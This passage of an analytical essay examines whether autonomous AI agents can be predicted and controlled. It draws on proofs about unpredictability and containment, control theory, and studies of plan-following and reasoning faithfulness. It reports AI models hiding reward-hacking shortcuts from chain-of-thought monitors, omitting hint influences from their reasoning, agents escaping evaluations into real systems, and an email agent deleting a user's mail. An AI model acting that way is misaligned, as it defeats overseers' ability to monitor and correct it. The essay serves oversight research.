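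Chess is an especially favorable example for this argument because everything Deep Blue does happens on the board and people only want it to win. In most other work, people also care about how a system reaches its goal. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. For example, knowing the aim of Yue's email agent was not enough to predict whether it would ask her before acting.

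### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

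The proof depends on the doubtful claim that anyone who can predict a decision is as smart as whoever made it. A spectator who runs a copy of Deep Blue on a faster computer can announce each move before the original plays it, without being any better at chess. Some of a superintelligence's decisions would also be easy to predict, because anybody would make them. The proof therefore works only for people without help like the spectator's, and only for decisions that take superior intelligence to find.

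Yampolskiy's stated claim is only that people cannot predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its final goals. He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between, much as they predict physical processes without following individual atoms.

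He also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because a system can be unpredictable within a limit and still be certain to stay inside it. Nobody can reliably predict the next move of a top chess program, but the move is certain to be legal because the program considers only legal moves.

### Whether anyone can know the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the risks of advanced AI, argue that nobody has this kind of knowledge about the systems that matter now. They start from what they call the prediction problem of finding a method to tell whether the results of running an AI system will fall within some target set, such as every outcome in which humanity survives or every outcome in which the system does not lie to its operators.

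They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every action. But they dispute that knowing a system's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system prefers it, avoids the prediction problem. They consider three views of what a utility function is.

On one view, a system's utility function is a summary of what the system does. Rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Whether a system wants to hurt people then depends on whether it tends to hurt people, which is what the observer was trying to predict. The argument is that using the utility function to make this prediction would therefore be circular.

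A summary of what a system has done so far is evidence about what it will do next, just as a rabbit's past meals are evidence about its next one. Using the summary to predict the system isn't circular, but the prediction can be wrong. For example, the CoinRun agent's behavior fitted the description "it wants the coin" until researchers moved the coin, and then the description no longer reliably predicted what the agent did.

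On another view, the system learns its utility function in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it is released into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned to value red ground. They argue that its developers could have known this beforehand only if they could already predict its behaviour.

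Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a way to measure which pressures during this training make a model's traits more or less common. If such measurements become reliable, developers could predict some of what a model will learn before the model acts on it. They would still have to check that the trait they measured was the one that mattered outside training.

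The remaining view is that engineers build the utility function in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a built-in utility function would solve the prediction problem, but call the kind required "a technological fantasy". Developers train the most promising systems to reduce an error score, and little about the finished system's behavior can be predicted from that score. The argument from goals works without further assumptions only when the utility function is built in, as it was in Deep Blue, so Deep Blue is a poor guide to present agents.

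The instruction a user types gives a language-model agent a goal that anyone can read. But people can predict the agent's behaviour from that instruction only if training has made the model follow instructions, including in situations unlike those it trained on. Such predictions are therefore still subject to uncertainty about what the model has learned.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that the prediction problem has no solution for highly intelligent systems. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

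1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty those results of its deliberation that affect how likely it is to cause an unacceptable outcome.
3. So there can be no such algorithm.

They support the second premise with three further claims. The algorithm would have to predict the agent's deliberation, since deliberation can change what the agent does. The algorithm would also have to be simpler than the agent. Finally, a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself.

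They argue from intuition, without a proof, that self-prediction is impossible. The intuition is that one can find out what one will decide only by weighing the reasons. They accept that a scientist with complete data about a man's brain might predict whether he will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the man himself couldn't save any time this way, because working through the data would take him much longer than choosing a meal. They also consider whether the intuition reflects only how human minds happen to work, and reply that any being that acts for reasons has to weigh them.

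Even if Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that deliberation is unpredictable, predicting that an agent will be safe requires less than predicting what it will decide. An agent with no access to a bank account can be sure that its deliberation won't end in a payment, even if it has no idea what it will decide. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a very intelligent agent might find a way into an account. That is a good reason to worry about how secure the account is, but it is a different objection from deliberation being unpredictable.

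Current models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own tendencies with what they actually did. A model's answers about itself scored 0.24 on the paper's measure of predictive accuracy, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35 when used to predict that same model. Asking the model about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking it about itself. The answers seem to reflect how AI systems tend to behave rather than what is distinctive about the model giving them, and the largest models were no better at describing what is distinctive about themselves. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour. So asking an agent what it will do is a weak method of prediction, and an outsider may do better.

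The demand for certainty is the self-prediction argument's greatest limitation. People routinely predict their own decisions with high probability. Someone can be fairly confident, without much thought, that they won't have ice cream tonight. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit this and conclude that their argument counts against provably safe AI but not against probabilistic predictions.

They reply that any probabilistic method should come with a provable margin of error because the stakes are so high, and that they know of no such method for these systems. They also cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system exposed to random disturbances must share that system's structure. A predictor good enough to control an advanced AI might then be as complex and dangerous as the AI itself.

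The reply based on the theorem is weaker, because a useful model can leave out most of the detail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids are so complicated that nobody can predict every cell without running the whole process, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld predicted their large-scale patterns with a simpler model.

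The claim that the agent could use the algorithm is also open to doubt. Developers might keep the algorithm from the agent, or keep the agent from reading its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc and say that nobody knows how to build a general learner that cannot learn one particular thing. But present language models normally cannot read their own parameters. Keeping it that way would require security rather than a new kind of learner, though security gets harder as models get better at breaking into computers.

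Finally, the predictor might be more complex than the agent without being intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard such a "stupid but complex" system as pure speculation. Chess endgame databases are a small-scale example. They are simply lists of the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, but they take up far more storage than a chess program. It is unclear whether anything similar could work for an agent operating freely on the internet, since nobody can list the situations it might meet.

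### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result about the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people.

Suppose there were such a test, Harm(R, D), which always gives the right answer about program R running on data D. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program:

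HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, and when it has finished, harm someone.

T is cut off from the outside world, so running it can't by itself hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops, and applying the harm test to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. Since Turing showed that no program can determine this for every T, no such harm test can exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single test for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with calculators. No general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will always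 behave like a calculator, but people still make reliable calculators.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the whole state of the world as its input, which would make a test for a restricted class of programs useless. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Besides, a system that can run a program may have no reason to. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, given enough time, but people mostly choose what to work on for reasons that others can understand.

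Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum side partly with Alfonseca and colleagues. They note that a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who says a system is safe. They seem right about who should provide the evidence, but that doesn't make the evidence impossible to provide.

A test can also avoid the theorem by approving only the programs it can prove harmless and rejecting all the rest. Such a test never approves a dangerous program, but it also rejects many harmless ones, so it isn't the complete test that the theorem rules out. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems entirely from components with proven properties, so that nobody has to test an arbitrary program.

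Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output and so always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in theory verify its behaviour by checking all 2^L possible inputs, but at 300 bits there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. They therefore prefer to check each output as the network produces it and to replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee is only as good as the definition of "unacceptable", and they acknowledge that writing this definition is the main difficulty.

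Their approach also assumes that the system stays as it was when its builders checked it, but even Yue's agent modified itself slightly when it added a rule to its own memory file. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system's safety will survive the next change it makes to itself. This result, too, is about systems in general, so developers could still check each particular change or allow only the kinds of change they know how to check. The system would then have less freedom to improve itself.

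Alfonseca and colleagues themselves acknowledge that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. Engineers already accept imperfect tests for most other software.

### Predictable and legible movement

An observer who knows a system's goal can use it to predict behaviour. People also do the reverse and infer the goal from the first few movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed that these two tasks favour different kinds of behaviour. A predictable motion is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. A legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

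Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups, which are 20 cm apart and 40 cm ahead of its hand, one to the left and one to the right. If a person at the table knows that the robot is going for the right-hand cup, they'll expect the hand to move straight to it. Someone who doesn't know the goal can't learn much from a straight path at first, because it looks much like the path to the other cup. The robot can make its goal clearer by swinging the hand out to the right.

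Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who expects efficient movement. In a simple version, the observer starts out thinking that both cups are equally likely and finds a path less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 10 cm it wastes. Partway through the movement, the probability they give to the right-hand cup is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d_left − d_right))

where d_left and d_right are the distances from the hand to each cup, in units of 10 cm.

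| Path | Hand's position partway | d_right | d_left | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 cm forward, 5 cm to the right | 2.06 | 2.50 | 61% |
| Swinging out | 20 cm forward, 15 cm to the right | 2.06 | 3.20 | 76% |

The detour adds about 4 cm to the path and makes the observer noticeably more confident. It would look a little odd to somebody who already knew which cup was the robot's target. A much wider swing might mislead everyone into thinking that the robot was reaching for something else.

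Software agents face a similar choice. If an agent's owner knows that it is archiving newsletters, she will expect it to work down the list. If she doesn't know whether it is archiving newsletters or all her old mail, the agent can make its goal clearer by first creating a folder called "Newsletters", even if the job doesn't need one.

A language model can also write down what it is going to do. A written plan is easier to understand than a detour, but it may be less trustworthy, because a model can write a plan without getting any closer to carrying it out. Swinging the arm to the right, by contrast, brings the hand closer to the right-hand cup.

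### Whether agents do what they write

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Over a single step, a model's stated action predicts its actual action very well. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and label their decision before making each move. The move contradicted the label in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang used a simple program to extract the decision from the models' ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26% for the two models it could be tried on. Most of these mismatches were the program's errors, as it often picked an option the model had mentioned and rejected.

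The decision followed less reliably from the reasoning before it. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule that it should raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than five percentage points. Then it called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An observer with only the numbers and the rule would have mispredicted these moves, though one who also knew that the model tended to be cautious could have allowed for it.

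Longer plans are much less reliable. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan and then carry it out one step at a time. Nothing forced the models to follow the plan. A plan counted as kept if the agent did all its checkable steps in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. On three benchmarks, covering simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repair, agents kept between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model. On WebArena, another web benchmark, they kept 42% to 68%.

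Agents followed short plans much more often than long ones. On the web-browsing benchmark, one model followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because one missed step breaks a plan. An agent with an independent 85% chance of following each step would complete 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans as written. An agent may also have good reason to depart from a plan when it discovers something new.

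Still, departing from the plan doesn't seem to have helped much. When Oota and colleagues used software that forced the agent to follow the structure of its plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The best method for the household tasks also tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so following the plan may not explain the whole gain there. Hirzel and Jabbarvand's *From Plan to Action* (2026) studied 21,120 runs by programming agents that had been given a plan to follow. Periodically reminding the agents of the plan reduced violations and improved results, but agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none.

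This affects the rule Yue's agent wrote for itself, which was to show its plan, get approval and then execute it. If she approves a plan with a dozen steps, she shouldn't assume the agent will carry out those steps in that order. She would have better reason to assume this if the harness enforced the plan.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

A model can also do what it said it would do without disclosing why. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave reasoning models questions with misleading hints and examined cases where the hint influenced the answer. In 11.8% of them, the model didn't mention the hint in either its reasoning or its answer. Where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. Someone who reads only the answer will therefore often miss an influence that the reasoning acknowledges, and the reasoning can omit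 it too.

A model's written reasoning is still useful. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used GPT-4o to check a more advanced model for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) during training. The advanced model often wrote in its reasoning how it meant to cheat. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read this reasoning than when it could see only the model's actions and outputs.

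Penalising a model for writing such things can make its reasoning less informative without stopping the behaviour. Google estimated the effect from a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training also acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

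In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It is one small experiment, but it fits the general point that written reasoning is most informative when nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

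Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts as one piece of evidence among several when it investigates misbehaviour by AI models. Its researchers also look at what alternatives the model had and whether changing the circumstances changes its behaviour. The CoinRun researchers used the same method on an agent that wrote nothing.

Written reasoning may also become less complete as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. If a model does more of its planning before it writes anything, an observer can learn less from reading what it writes.

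## Controllability and whether it needs prediction

If new reasoning techniques leave less for people to read, some agents will be harder to predict. Yue's experience suggests that people could still control those agents, contrary to the second premise of the argument linking autonomy to irresponsibility. When she reached the Mac mini, she couldn't have said which command her agent would issue next, but she could still kill its processes.

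Any claim about controllability has to specify who can control which behaviour, by what means and how fast. OpenClaw's developers could change which phrases halt a run, but not in time to save Yue's inbox. Changing how reliably the underlying model follows instructions was up to the company that trained it.

### Goals, interventions and limits

A person can control an agent by setting its goal, by intervening while it runs, or by limiting what it can do. Setting a goal may take only a sentence and covers steps that nobody has thought of, but it depends on the agent pursuing that goal. Intervening means stopping the agent, correcting it or taking over. It lets a person deal with surprises, provided they are watching and are quick enough. Limits, such as withholding a tool or a password, work even if nobody is watching and the agent has misunderstood its goal. (Control of any kind is easier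 if the system is corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction.)

Read-only access to Yue's inbox would have kept the agent from deleting any emails, however long it looped, but it would also have kept the agent from clearing the inbox, which was its job. Limits contain a system by preventing certain actions, but directing a system means getting it to do what someone wants.

Containing a system usually takes less knowledge of it than directing it does, just as building a fence for horses requires knowing little more about them than how high they jump. But someone still has to notice if the system escapes. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, and the laboratories quickly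 tightened their restrictions. Tighter restrictions make another escape less likely, but they don't help anyone detect one.

### The control-theory definition

Control engineers call a system controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to any other state in a finite time. For a linear system that moves in steps, there is a simple test. Write the system as

x′ = Ax + Bu

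Here x is a list of n numbers describing the present state, x′ is the state one step later, and u is the controller's input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. An input moves the state along B at once. One step later A has transformed that push into AB, then into A²B, and so on, so these are the only directions in which inputs can ever move the state.

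Take a state made up of two numbers, y and z, with A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, the system is

y′ = y + u
z′ = 2z

AB is (1, 0), the same as B, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. The number z doubles at every step, and no input affects it. If it starts at 3, it will be 6, then 12, and 3,072 after ten steps, so anyone can predict it exactly.

If B is (1, 1) instead, the input acts on both numbers. AB is then (1, 2), so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. Starting from y = 0 and z = 3, an input of −12 followed by one of 12 brings both numbers to zero. Without any input, z would still double at every step, as predictably as before.

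A system can pass the test even if it needs very large inputs to reach a state or can't stay there afterwards. In the controllable version, a controller can bring the system to y = 0 and z = 5. Keeping z at 5 would then take an input of −5 at every step, and each of those inputs would also push y away from 0.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Now take a single number that moves at random:

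x′ = x + u + w

Suppose a fair coin toss sets w to +1 or −1 at each step. Without any input, the random moves add up. If x starts at zero, its variance is 1 after one step and 100 after a hundred steps, by which time x is typically about 10 away from zero.

A controller that measures x and sets u = −x cancels the error that has built up. The next state is then w, so x stays within 1 of zero. The controller corrects each error after it occurs, without predicting any of the coin tosses.

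It does have to know roughly what its own input does. Suppose that one unit of input really moves x by b units. Then setting u = −x gives

x′ = (1 − b)x + w

and the errors stay bounded as long as b is between 0 and 2. If b is 1.5, the controller overcorrects every time, but x settles within 2 of zero. If b is 2.5, each correction creates a bigger error than the one it was meant to remove. If b is −1, the controller pushes the wrong way and doubles the error at every step. So feedback can cope with a poor estimate of an input's strength, but the controller must at least get the direction right.

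Neither property implies the other, since z is perfectly predictable and beyond control, while x is easy to control although nobody can predict what will disturb it. All four combinations occur in ordinary life and in AI:

| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | Whether a lamp is on; which messages a mail filter archives under rules its owner can edit | The time of high tide; further deletions by Yue's agent, as seen from her phone |
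| **Unpredictable** | Where a dog on a short lead goes; which trip under $1,000 an agent picks, if the customer can change it before paying | When an earthquake strikes; what an escaped agent does on a stranger's server |

Control can also create predictability. Anyone who knows the controller is working can predict that x will be within 1 of zero a thousand steps from now. That prediction would be hopeless without the controller.

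SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, contrasts today's agents with older autonomous systems, which were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. Agents based on language models can respond differently to the same input, and their workings are hard to observe. The second problem is probably the bigger one for a controller that relies on feedback. The controller could keep the coin tosses from doing lasting harm only because it could measure x.

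### How many responses a controller needs

Feedback of this kind corrects errors after they occur. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, asked what it takes to prevent them. In a game he described in 1956, a disturbance occurs, a regulator sees it and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

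With eight possible disturbances and two possible responses, there must be at least four outcomes. Each response can turn only one disturbance into any given outcome, so two responses can bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 8 = 3 and the responses have log₂ 2 = 1, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety remain in the outcomes. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety.

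A disturbance can set a dial to any position from 0 to 7, and a regulator can either leave it there or turn it back four places. The regulator leaves positions 0 to 3 alone and turns 4 to 7 back to 0 to 3, so four outcomes remain. A regulator that could turn the dial any number of places could always return it to 0.

A person with only a few buttons can sometimes control an agent with thousands of possible actions, depending on which outcomes the person needs to tell apart. If positions 0 to 3 are all acceptable, two responses are enough. A stop button also breaks Ashby's assumption, because it leads to the same outcome, a halted agent, whatever the agent was about to do. But if the person also cares how much of their mail is left, stopping after ten deletions and stopping after two hundred are different outcomes, and the button can't undo deletions.

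The law therefore implies that directing an agent is much harder than halting it. The regulator needs enough responses, and it must also choose the right one for each disturbance.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The good regulator theorem, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, comes from Ashby and Roger Conant's paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title is right, control needs something like prediction, since people use models to predict.

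The theorem establishes less than the title suggests. Roughly, it shows that, among regulators that keep the outcome as uniform as possible, the simplest always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model. Suppose a room can be freezing, chilly or warm, and the best policy is to heat it unless it is warm. A heater that does this counts as a model of the room, although it treats two of the three states alike and can't forecast anything.

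Critics, including the mathematician John Baez, have questioned whether the proof supports the title. The theorem applies only to the simplest of the best regulators, whereas engineers usually accept one that is good enough. It also gives no method for building a regulator. The controller that sets u = −x satisfies the theorem because its response depends only on the state, but it doesn't forecast the coin tosses. The theorem also doesn't require a regulator to be as complex as the system, since a single response can cover any number of states.

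Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2025. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A person who wants to direct an agent towards many different ends probably needs a predictive model of the agent too, though keeping one quantity steady requires much less.

### Reaction delay

The controller that sets u = −x has the advantage of measuring the current value of x. If its measurements are one step old and it cancels the old value, it will keep correcting errors it has already corrected, and x will swing back and forth more and more widely. People make the same mistake in an unfamiliar shower when they turn the tap again before the hot water has arrived.

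A better controller stores its last correction, calculates where x would be now if nothing else had disturbed it, and cancels that. It can't cancel coin tosses it hasn't measured, so two steps' worth of noise remains instead of one. With a delay of ten steps, eleven steps' worth remains. The longer the delay, the more a controller depends on prediction, and the more damage unpredictable events can do before it responds.

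Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and the person watching it needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake, decide what to do and press stop. The agent will take ten actions before it stops. If it is moving newsletters to an archive folder, the person can move them back, but if it is emailing clients, ten clients will already have received the emails. A delay like this is tolerable only if the person can undo what the agent does in the meantime.

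In Anthropic's study, about 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. If that rate applied independently to each of the ten actions, the chance that at least one was irreversible would be about 8%. An agent ten times as fast would take a hundred actions in the same time, and the chance would be about 55%. These figures are probably too low, because a run that has gone wrong may well contain more irreversible actions than an average one.

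People may also take a long time to notice that anything is wrong. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes aircraft automation that compensates for trouble, such as ice building up on a wing, without showing the crew that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limits, and then take over too late or unprepared. Alarms are the usual remedy, but the paper points out that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late.

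A designer could instead delay every irreversible action by 20 seconds and let the rest go ahead at full speed, much as many email programs do with an "undo send" button. Or the agent could display its next ten actions, which would give the person the same 20 seconds as long as the agent kept to the list. Either way, the person needs to foresee an irreversible action only early enough to stop it. They don't need to foresee reversible actions, though undoing too many would soon take more time than the agent saved.

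### Observable, predictable and directable partners

Researchers who design teams of people and robots have a broader list of what control requires. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.) says that partners in a joint task need to be observable, predictable and directable. A partner is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It is predictable if others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. Directability covers orders, suggestions, and warnings that are likely to change what a partner does.

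These requirements apply in both directions. A blind person relies on a guide dog to find the way, and so now needs to control where the dog leads them.

Johnson et al. cite a field study of scientists working with a robot in the desert, where all three properties were missing. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over some actions that only the robot could perform. Yue, watching from her phone, lacked only directability.

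Not everyone treats predictability as a separate requirement. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, list only observability and directability. They count seeing what a machine will do next as part of observability, so the disagreement is partly about how to classify the same needs.

How much prediction people need also depends on what they are doing with the machine. Two people carrying a table downstairs have to anticipate each other's movements because they move at the same time. Someone who only has to stop a robot before it reaches the stairs needs to know much less. Johnson et al. therefore advise designers to provide enough of each property for the task rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

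Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable, which could discourage operators from adapting in turn. One remedy they discuss is a policy, a rule that people can change while the agent is running, without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation. For example, a policy against deleting mail would make an agent more predictable about deletions, even if it was inventive in other ways.

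### Steering a language model as it writes

Engineers have started to apply these ideas to language models. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys methods that change a model's input, parameters or activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that engineers learned to run jet engines and chemical plants safely without fully understanding them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. They describe a way to apply the same approach to a network's activations. A simple formula, fitted beforehand to labelled examples, uses the activations in one layer to estimate a property of the text, such as its negativity. If the estimate is within a permitted range, the controller does nothing. If it is too high, the controller makes the smallest change to the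 activations that brings the estimate back to the limit, before the next layer uses them.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b, and the formula for negativity is a + 2b. If the reading is 0.9 and the limit is 0.6, the smallest change that brings the reading down to the limit lowers a by 0.06 and b by 0.12, which reduces the reading by 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3. In the results that Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, this method made the output of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, less negative while keeping it as natural as before. A similar controller slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

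The controller doesn't predict what the model will write, but it depends entirely on its measurement. If a model could express hostility in a way the formula didn't detect, the controller wouldn't intervene. Amo Alonso and Pavone also point out that nobody has yet combined controllers acting on different parts of the process, so one may interfere with another. They consider a person's intervention in the conversation the last line of defence, because the model has already finished its reply by the time the person sees it.

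### Testing which outputs a user can reach

Before trying to steer a model towards a result, one might ask whether the model can reach it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) called a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce that sentence with probability close to 1.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a controllability test that works on any model without access to its internals. It treats a conversation as a control system in which the user's messages are the inputs and a scoring program measures each reply, for example by rating its formality from 0 to 1. A score is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of messages produces it, and the model is controllable over a range of scores if every score in the range is reachable from every opening. A single unusual opening could make a model fail this test,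 so in the experiments each score only has to be reachable from at least 90% of openings.

To estimate what is reachable, a tester divides the scores into N bins, holds m conversations with randomly chosen requests, and records which bins the replies fall into. If a bin comes up with probability p, then m conversations will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the tester needs

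m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and also at least N conversations. With ten bins and both p and δ set to 5%, that comes to 104. The tester then repeats the process from other openings and keeps only the bins that the model reached from all of them. A bin that fewer than 90% of openings can reach has less than a 0.25% chance of surviving 57 random openings. Each opening needs its own batch of conversations, and because any batch might miss a bin, each has to meet a stricter standard. Allowing each batch a risk of 1 in 2,000 would take 194 conversations per opening, or about 11,000 altogether.

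Cheng and colleagues tried this on three small language models, asking for a story with a specified level of formality and giving feedback for up to five turns. None of the models was fully controllable when the request included no examples. Google's Gemma3-4B could reach barely half of the formality scale. With five examples in the request, Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B could reach the whole scale, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the requested formality and that of the last reply.

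Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable when asked for an even or an odd number. Qwen3-4B did that perfectly, but when asked for sentences with a given average word length, it could reach only 7% of the range. It tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Larger versions of Qwen3 were more controllable, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

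A system may be able to reach every output without reliably producing the one a user asks for. A machine that ignored all requests and rolled a die would eventually reach all six numbers, so it would pass a test of reachability, though it would not meet the stricter definition in *Taming AI Bots*. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for images with a given colour saturation, two models covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. They therefore also measure how closely outputs follow requests. Letting the language models choose words at random made them follow requests less closely but did not change the broad pattern of results.

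A score that the test marked as "unreachable" was out of reach only for the kinds of request that Cheng and colleagues had sampled. They had checked by hand that some prompt could produce the formality levels they requested. They state that their guarantees do not apply to a different set of requests, openings or measurements. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who reproduce the formality results, nevertheless write that certificates of this kind hold regardless of how prompts are distributed. The formula doesn't support that, because p is the probability of an output under the tester's own choice of prompts.

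This matters most for containment, where the aim is to show that a model cannot reach a bad output. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. With p and δ at 5%, 72 conversations would be enough, but a tester could easily miss an unsafe reply that occurs once in a hundred conversations. To detect one that occurs once in a million, the tester would need about 3.7 million conversations.

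Moreover, attackers choose their prompts deliberately. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short prompts that would make a model continue a Wikipedia passage with the correct next token (a word or part of a word). It found one of ten tokens or fewer more than 97% of the time. The paper concludes that standard measures of how likely a model is to produce an output can't guarantee that no prompt will elicit it.

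## Whether autonomous systems are harder to control

People can often control what they cannot predict, so autonomy can make a system less predictable without making it harder to control. But autonomy might still undermine control directly. One argument for this is about what people give up when they delegate, and another is about what an agent with a goal has reason to do.

### The argument from delegation

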